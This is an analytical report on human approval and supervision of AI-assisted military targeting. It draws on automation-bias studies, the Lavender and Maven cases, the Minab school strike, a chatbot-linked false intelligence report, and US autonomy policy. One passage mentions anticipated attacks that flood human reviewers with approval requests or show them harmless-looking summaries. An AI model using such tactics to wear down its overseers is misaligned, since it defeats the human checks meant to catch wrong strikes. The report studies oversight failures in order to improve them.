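Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

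### Watching a machine that usually works

In all these experiments, people had to respond to each case as it arrived, as an approver does. A supervisor may wait for hours before anything needs a response. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this kind of monitoring in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more of the double steps within the first half-hour of a two-hour session.

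Supervisors can also lose track of the situation. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a car-navigation task with different amounts of computer help. When the computer failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to decide than those who had been doing the task by hand. They seem to have taken in the data but understood its meaning less well. These effects were smaller when the task was only partly automated.

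In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload while it worked, but they coped worse when it failed. This harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Software that recommends which target to strike is already selecting actions, even if a person approves every strike.

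The approver and the supervisor therefore face different risks, which partly overlap. The approver is mainly at risk of errors of commission, because a recommendation is already on the screen with a button to accept it. The supervisor is mainly at risk of fading attention, a poor grasp of the situation, and errors of omission, since a machine that has misjudged something usually raises no alarm. The two also see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan can't catch a mistake in one of the detailed commands that carry it out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people should supervise an agent while it runs, because reviewing its output does not reliably catch its errors. That may be right, but people's attention is known to fade when they supervise.

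Reliable software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. In the model, therefore, *c* tends to fall when *e* does. Suppose better software cuts wrong proposals from ten in 100 to one, and an approver who reviews every proposal becomes careless and catches 30 per cent of the errors instead of 60. Wrong strikes still fall, from four to 0.7 for every 100 proposals. But if bad weather then raises the software's error rate back to ten in 100, the careless approver lets seven wrong strikes through instead of four.

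### How many vehicles can one person handle?

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how well 42 US Navy personnel could supervise eight, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants' performance and awareness of the situation were both significantly worse. The results also suggested that, more generally, people start to do badly once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

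That limit changes the earlier estimate for uncrewed vessels, because an operator who could look after ten by working without a pause should have no more than seven. The limit is probably more useful than the count of missiles, since newer vehicles may need much less attention than the ones in the simulation. It applies only to busy operators, though, and someone watching seven vessels on a quiet night is more likely to fail from boredom.

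The number of vehicles a person can handle also depends on how often the machines ask for help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes demonstrations in which an AI agent asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure, but adds that these demonstrations don't establish the right threshold for asking, especially when one operator has many agents. A low threshold could push the operator over the 70 per cent limit, and the operator might hear about a problem too late if the threshold is high.

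### When the person makes things worse

On American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick while the catapult launches them. The flight computer sets the angle at which the jet has to leave the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Pilots are still responsible for the aircraft, but the flight manual tells them to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

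The earlier model left out this kind of harm by assuming that people never reject a correct proposal. Let *f* be the share of the machine's right decisions that a person wrongly overrules. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a review by someone with time to check everything helps only when

*e · c > (1 − e) · f*.

If a machine is wrong one time in ten and the person reviewing it catches 60 per cent of its errors, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if the person overrules fewer than about one in 15 of its right decisions. If the machine is wrong one time in 100, that limit falls to about one in 165, and few people overrule right decisions so rarely. But wrongly approving a strike and wrongly blocking one are often not equally harmful. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed valid one, reviewing the more accurate machine reduces total harm as long as the person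 vetoes fewer than six in ten of its right decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. When the person was better than the AI, the pair tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, adding the person tended to worsen its results. Few of these tasks resembled combat, but the result suggests that adding a human approver could make a machine less accurate if it is already more accurate than the approver.

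The Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample to the catapult. Its software could push the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots struggled to override it in an emergency because they had too little information about how it worked and too little practice responding to it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS uses the case to argue against the assumption that machines will handle routine work while people step in for anything unusual.

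A catapult launch is also one of the most repeatable operations in naval aviation, and the computer doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. The launch is a good precedent for firing automatically at a missile seconds from the hull, but not for leaving a list of suspected fighters to software.

### What has helped

Showing people their mistakes produced the largest improvement, though the evidence is thin. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions to a first round of programming tasks had done, the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the rise. A visible failure also seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.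 If that pattern holds in larger samples, the effect of a safety briefing after an accident may wear off within a few uneventful engagements.

The case for training rests mostly on the West Point comparison, which can't separate the effect of training from ability or from the kind of person who goes to West Point. Frequent use of AI agents did not make the programmers any better at catching errors, so familiarity with a tool is probably no substitute for skill at the task itself.

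Telling people how reliable the machine is gives mixed results. The cadets relied more on the better-tested adviser, as one would want. This could not improve their answers, because the researchers had made all the advice right or wrong at random, so that adviser was no more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear average benefit from showing the AI's confidence or an explanation. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can even increase misplaced trust, and the designs that work best make people verify the output independently.

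One way to reduce overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar techniques on 199 people. The techniques reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but people liked them less. But the participants in the drone experiment had all given their own answer first, and they still reversed most of the identifications that the robot disputed. Answering first also takes time, which an officer with 12 seconds to decide doesn't have.

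People could also review fewer cases and spend longer on each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a proposal from Microsoft to send only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. An officer with 20 minutes could then spend five on each of four hard cases, instead of 20 seconds on each of 60. The report gives no measured effect for this proposal. A mistake the machine makes with high confidence might never reach the officer, and an enemy could exploit the filter. The report also mentions research anticipating attacks that would wear reviewers out with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

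### Volunteers and ships' crews

Most of these participants were less skilled than a warship's crew. The cadets did much better than the public, and skilled programmers did much better than beginners, so a trained operator should catch more errors than an average volunteer, at least on a familiar task.

Other differences suggest that people would supervise machines less reliably in combat than in these studies. Half of the advice in the West Point study was wrong, and a third of the programming tasks contained a hidden defect. Errors should be much rarer in a system good enough to put on a ship, and people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Laboratory participants also know that someone is testing them, and nobody dies if they are wrong. No survey reproduces the stress the crew of the Vincennes were under.

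The experiments also test people one at a time, whereas on a ship several sailors look at the same track. One of them may notice what the others have missed, but they may also reinforce each other's mistake, or fail to object firmly enough, as happened on the Gettysburg. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how well cadets identify aircraft at the end of a long night watch.

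## What happened when people approved targets that software had proposed?

The wars in Gaza and Iran have tested human approval on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. The evidence from them is messier, because much of it comes from anonymous officials and there are few accounts of approvals that went well. In the cases reporters have described in most detail, a person was formally in the loop and something still went wrong.

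### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli military software that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. Yuval Abraham described it in *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine that relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

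An officer still had to authorise each bombing. According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. The army did not require officers to find out why the software had chosen someone, or to look at the raw intelligence. Another passage, in Common Dreams, quotes a source called B., who said a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

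The Israeli military disputes this account of the human role. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirms that its intelligence officers use AI but says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Both accounts could be literally true, since an officer who checks only a target's sex before authorising a bombing is still in the loop. They differ on how much judgement officers exercised, and the army could settle much of that by publishing how long officers took to decide and how many targets they rejected.

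+972 also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. In the earlier model, *e* was 0.1 and *r* was 1, since an officer looked at every target. But checking a target's sex can only catch a mistake if the person is a woman. If Lavender wrongly marked a man, perhaps because he shared a name with a militant, the officer had no way to notice. So *c* was close to zero, and requiring approval prevented hardly any wrong strikes. If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army may not have tried to bomb everyone listed.

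The number of targets doesn't explain why officers spent only 20 seconds on each one. Approving 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Thirty officers working eight hours a day could finish the ten-minute reviews in 26 days, and an army at war can find 30 officers if it considers the job important. The extra time would have helped only if the officers had used it to examine the raw intelligence.

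### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used a different kind of software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Palantir program that puts data from drones, satellites, radars and written reports on a single map. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. People are supposed to review and validate the software's labels during this process.

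In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times what was possible before. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus puts the campaign's total at 13,500 strikes, almost all with Maven's support. Pentagon policy still required people to select every target, according to Defense One.

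A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person who reviewed 1,000 targets without a break would have 86 seconds for each. With *k* people working in parallel, each target gets *k* times as long. More generally, if *k* reviewers each spend *H* hours on *N* targets, the time for each target is

*t = kH/N*.

| Reviewers | Hours each spends reviewing | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
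| 20 | 24 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 8 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 8 a day for 30 days | 4.8 hours |
| 2,000 | 8 | 16 hours |

The time anyone spent looking at a target in Iran depended on actual staffing and advance preparation, so the 86 seconds is not an estimate of it. CENTCOM had been preparing for a long time. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, describes a target list that the United States compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. Reviewers would also have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strikes.

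Targeting cells may be getting smaller. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps using Maven and about 20 people matched the targeting performance of a celebrated cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the older cell's work was probably clerical, so the time spent on analysis may have fallen by much less than the number of staff. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. The 20 people with Maven would still do only a third as much, even if the software did all the gathering.

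These figures are rough, and Cukor was probably estimating, but they cast some doubt on CSIS's judgement that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". It can do so if commanders use the time it saves for checking, but if they use it to cut staff or strike ten times as many targets, each target gets less human analysis than before.

Witnesses raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

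### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, in the Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) gives the fullest account of the day. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has since identified 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children, all 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

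The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures later showed a separate entrance, a playground and sports markings. The American target database still listed the building as a military site.

One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military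 target" (Kaine, 2026).

Those repeated reviews probably gave no more protection than one review would have. If each reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors independently, three reviewers together miss only about 6 per cent, but if all three consult the same wrong record, the second and third add nothing. Albergotti similarly argues that, in the last review before the strike, people who didn't compare new satellite pictures with old ones had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

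Cohen reports in the CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Target vetting, a further step that checks the underlying intelligence, was optional. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

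A list of protected sites might have stopped the strike too. But Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the office that was updating the Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that the updates stopped and that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

The official inquiry has moved slowly. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated data may have caused the mistake. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April. CENTCOM was still holding it in July, and the Pentagon had not published it by late October. President Trump said "I don't think it was us" but later accepted that old intelligence or an American error was possible.

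It is nevertheless now well established that the United States was responsible and that the data was outdated. Several news organisations reached the same conclusions through their own sources, and the satellite pictures show the fence. Maven's role is much less certain.

### Did Maven choose the school?

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who had built the target list were to blame. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard's compound would have been a fixed target that people had selected long in advance. In this account, Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used, scans and summarises documents. The Decoder gives the software a larger role, reporting that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

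In September, Bloomberg reported on the unpublished inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's summary in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), officials described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

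These accounts are fairly consistent if people put the site on the list years ago, Maven used the list to recommend striking the site that day, and an officer approved. The software would then have passed on a human mistake and perhaps made the listing look more current than it was. This is only an inference, and the sources may have reasons to shift blame, either to the database if they helped build Maven or to Maven if they approved the strike.

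Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because the software is one part of a larger targeting system. That seems right here, since a recommendation based on an outdated record is wrong even if the software works as intended.

Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that, after the strike, Palantir changed Maven to re-review its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Both changes suggest that the earlier checks were too weak, regardless of who first made the mistake.

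How much such a check helps depends on the source the software uses. MIDB listed the school as a naval facility, so checking it again would have repeated the error. Some targeting experts would rather have the software compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This might well have caught the error in Minab, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

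The map check could also take little staff time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong because the records are old. The check flags seven of them, and it also flags 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones by mistake. Reviewers then have about 57 targets to look at, which at half an hour each would take some 28 hours, or under an hour and a half for 20 people. Three wrong targets would still get through, and the other seven would too if commanders dismissed the flags as they reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings.

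### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst who prepared the report with the help of AI had misidentified the cargo. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays its account.

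The AI tool was a chatbot, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), and officials discovered the error shortly before the operation was due to start. Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war".

Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias, but nobody has publicly explained how the analyst used the chatbot, how long anyone spent reviewing the report, or how officials found the mistake. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components or accurately summarised a bad source. The analyst may have checked its answer carelessly or not at all.

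Whatever happened, the commanders were further removed from the software than the officers who approved Lavender's targets, who at least knew that a machine had marked the person. A commander who reads an intelligence report normally assumes that an analyst vouches for it. If the report doesn't disclose which claims came from a chatbot, the commander can't know which ones need checking. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

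The boarding of the ship never took place. That may count as a success for human oversight if somebody whose job was to check the report went back to the evidence, but if the correction came by luck, the case is closer to a failure that happened to do no harm.

### Was the approval empty?

One way to read these cases is that an officer's approval had become a formality, because the software and the list behind it had in practice already determined the decision. Lavender strongly supports this reading if +972's sources are right, since a 20-second check of only the target's sex could hardly have stopped a wrong strike on a man.

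Minab fits it less well. Reviewers there missed the error, but nobody has shown that they were careless with the information they had. On the evidence so far, a conscientious officer who spent an hour reading the database could still have approved the school as a target.

The other reading is that the faults lay in data, rules and tempo, and would have occurred without AI. In 1999, long before Maven, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave Congress an explanation that could also apply to Minab. According to TRT World, he said that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

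The school would probably have been in danger in a slower campaign too. It was on the target list before the war, and a supposed naval base so close to the Strait of Hormuz would have been an obvious early target. This reading better explains at least how the error at Minab began.

But "would have occurred without AI" is too strong for the campaign as a whole, because tempo affects how many errors do harm. If one target in 100 is wrong, striking 1,000 a day instead of 100 means ten mistakes a day instead of one. Speed also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake in Minab had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If it took three days, then at 100 targets a day, 700 of the first 1,000 would not yet have been struck, and staff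 could have rechecked the records for those. At the actual pace, all of the first 1,000 had been struck by the second morning.

The rules and the software are harder to separate in the case of Lavender. The army decided how little checking to require, and a different army could have used the same list as a starting point for investigation. But without the software, officers would have had to find 37,000 suspects some other way, and they would probably have learned something about each one in the process.

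### What this implies for governance roles

If approval is only a formality, the Navy would lose little protection by dropping it and would get rid of the false sense of security that Kahn warned about. That is a reason not to pretend that approval is a safeguard, but it doesn't show that governing decisions would work better than making them. An army can also make approval meaningful by assigning more officers and giving them more time and access to the raw intelligence. Judging by the arithmetic for Lavender, this need not take a lot of resources.

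If the faults lie in data, rules and tempo, the case for governance looks stronger, because people in governance roles control all three. Someone has to decide how old a satellite picture may be, when vetting is compulsory and how many targets a day the reviewers can handle. Better decisions on these points might have saved the children in Minab, while having another officer approve the strike from the same record would not have.

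People were already governing in both wars, and they did it badly. The Israeli army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, a single decision about tens of thousands of people. The commanders who bypassed the warnings about old intelligence also made one decision that covered many targets. A navy that moved people away from individual strikes would ask them to make more decisions like these. The commanders had more time than an officer whose ship is seconds from being hit by a missile, and they still put speed first.

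A better rule would keep any target with old intelligence off the list until someone had verified it. This would be a gate in Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch, which applies to data as well as to weapons. A warning that a busy commander can dismiss is a weak switch, because the strike goes ahead unless somebody acts on it. If 200 of 1,000 targets had old records and each took half an hour to verify, 20 people could check them all in five hours, if they had recent pictures. The rule would delay strikes on some valid targets. That is usually a small loss for a building, which will still be there the next day, but a commander might reasonably want an exception for a site that is about to launch missiles. The exception should then cover only that site and carry the commander's name.

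Governance also depends on audits that supervisors can read and use to correct rules, and the aftermath of Minab is discouraging. The American military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, the last of which reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this last stage for Minab by early July. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes against Iran and could have used that information.

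The Pentagon had also understaffed this kind of work before the war. Its office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, the month of the strike, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That office doesn't approve targets, and seven more officials there might not have saved the school. But the department was having trouble filling ten posts of this sort, and it will need many more if it wants its people to govern machines.

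## What do law and policy require of the human role?

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot a weapon fires, and no treaty clearly does either. Most of the existing rules would let people govern a weapon instead of deciding each case, though they differ on what those people must know and do beforehand.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it again within 90 days, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

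### Judgement without a loop

The Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has never formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. For example, a gun that defends a ship against missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town would need different levels.

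People can exercise this judgement well before a weapon fires. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard calls for human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, rather than manual control. Someone could meet the standard by studying an area and then releasing a weapon that finds its own targets there.

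Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive contains the phrase "human in the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out its absence from the 2012 version.

The Pentagon's directive has allowed autonomous weapons, after a review, since 2012, but officials have sometimes spoken as if it required a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes an Army colonel, Marc Pelini, who told reporters in 2021 that his office, which dealt with defences against drones, had no authority to take the human out of the loop. A year earlier, Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy had told senators that some systems needed to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to keep up. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous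 decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore". Many people mistook remarks like this for a change of policy.

The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and know how to switch its functions on and off. On a strict reading, the Gettysburg fell short of this because its crew didn't know that its identification equipment had failed.

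### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters service.

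Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before the weapon enters service, they must verify that people have shown this judgement with the real controls and training, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

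Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The most important for a navy is the "operator-supervised" weapon that defends a crewed ship against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. This covers the automatic modes of Aegis and Phalanx. The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets (equipment, not people), and commanders need specific approval to use the weapon for anything else.

The exemption applies only if the weapon's design lets the operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The half-second veto Singer described for the C-RAM gun probably does not meet this condition, but the department sets no minimum time.

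Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, are also exempt. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel doesn't. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can also qualify if crews use tactics that make it likely the missile will find only the chosen target.

The distinction is less clear when a targeted group moves. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the drones arrive, and it isn't clear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one. The same problem could arise with missile boats that disperse among fishing boats. If the drones may search, they are selecting individual targets much as an autonomous weapon does, without having gone through the senior review.

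A weapon's category can also depend on how people choose to use it. Anduril's Altius drone could plausibly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act on its own matters as much as its technical ability to do so. The directive partly deals with this by requiring a review of any weapon designed to have an autonomous mode, even if crews rarely use that mode.

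The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the defence authorization law for fiscal 2026, the department must tell Congress within 30 days, in an unclassified notice, what the waiver covers, why it was necessary and how long it should last. Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in the law, which doesn't require the department to send another notice if the waiver runs longer than expected.

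Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a department expert said the process had started but the details were classified. If only a few weapons have gone through it, even the department has little experience to judge how well it catches problems.

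### Software that proposes targets

The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon. So the sea mine, the clearest example of a weapon with the human out of the loop, falls outside the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy. The exclusion of systems that aren't weapons has wider effects, because under the usual reading it covers most decision-support software. The directive therefore doesn't require any review of whether an officer acting on Maven's recommendations has enough time or information.

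CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should close this gap when it updates the directive. In Ukraine, one drone strike can require three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander. CSIS expects software to take over much of that work and assign targets to hundreds or thousands of drones. It therefore proposes applying the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

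That makes sense for software that can launch an attack by itself, but it wouldn't cover a system that waits for a person's approval, even if the person approves everything. Lavender, as +972's sources described it, would be outside the definition because an officer had to authorise each bombing. DiNapoli also sees a regulatory gap in how the department develops targets, and closing it would require rules for the human check as well as the machine.

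The US Defense Department's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply to software like Maven. People must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. They must also be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. The principles are sensible, but they leave almost every decision about how to meet these requirements to the people who put them into practice.

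### The January 2026 strategy and the auditors

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, the memo with the "Speed Wins" heading, changed what the department means by responsible AI. According to a 14 October report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the term now includes using models without supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also calls for an "AI first" fighting force and sets new timelines for developing AI. GAO reports that the strategy measures success by how new tools affect the mission, which is different from measuring how carefully people check those tools.

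GAO found that the office of the chief digital and AI officer, which oversees responsible AI, has problems with collaboration and staffing. The office writes guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work to implement it. GAO recommended that the office define who does what in the forum where these bodies meet to resolve problems, and how often they meet. This suggests that the department still hadn't settled some basic arrangements four years after publishing its plan for responsible AI.

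In August 2025, the AI officer also moved down the hierarchy, reporting to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. In February 2026, the department counted 378 uses of AI, but only three of ten authorised responsible-AI posts were filled. Three people could not have examined that many uses closely, even with help from the services.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's objection to suppliers' usage policies soon led to a public dispute. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

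On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

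Anthropic's limit on weapons would have been stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review. A supplier has some grounds for setting such a limit, because it may know better than a commander where its model fails. But a supplier is outside the chain of command, and an armed force can't easily make plans that depend on a company that might change its terms during a war.

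NSPM-11 reflects the second view. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government alone then decides how much human judgement is enough, which makes it more important that its own rules are clear.

The memorandum is not very clear about the human role. It requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A supervisor or an auditor could do this without approving anything. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable, but in a passage about privacy, free speech and unlawful surveillance that doesn't mention the use of force.

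NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance apparently included the framework DiNapoli quotes, which barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The administration may have replaced that rule in the new memorandum's classified annex.

### What Congress might add

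The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stronger rule in June 2026, in its draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive only requires designers to make such judgement possible, whereas the committee's wording would require the department to ensure that people use it. A commander could no longer cite a well-designed screen as sufficient if the officers using it approved everything within seconds.

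The committee would also require systems to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop, and include a fail-safe for manual control. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A separate database would collect failures and near misses. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting.

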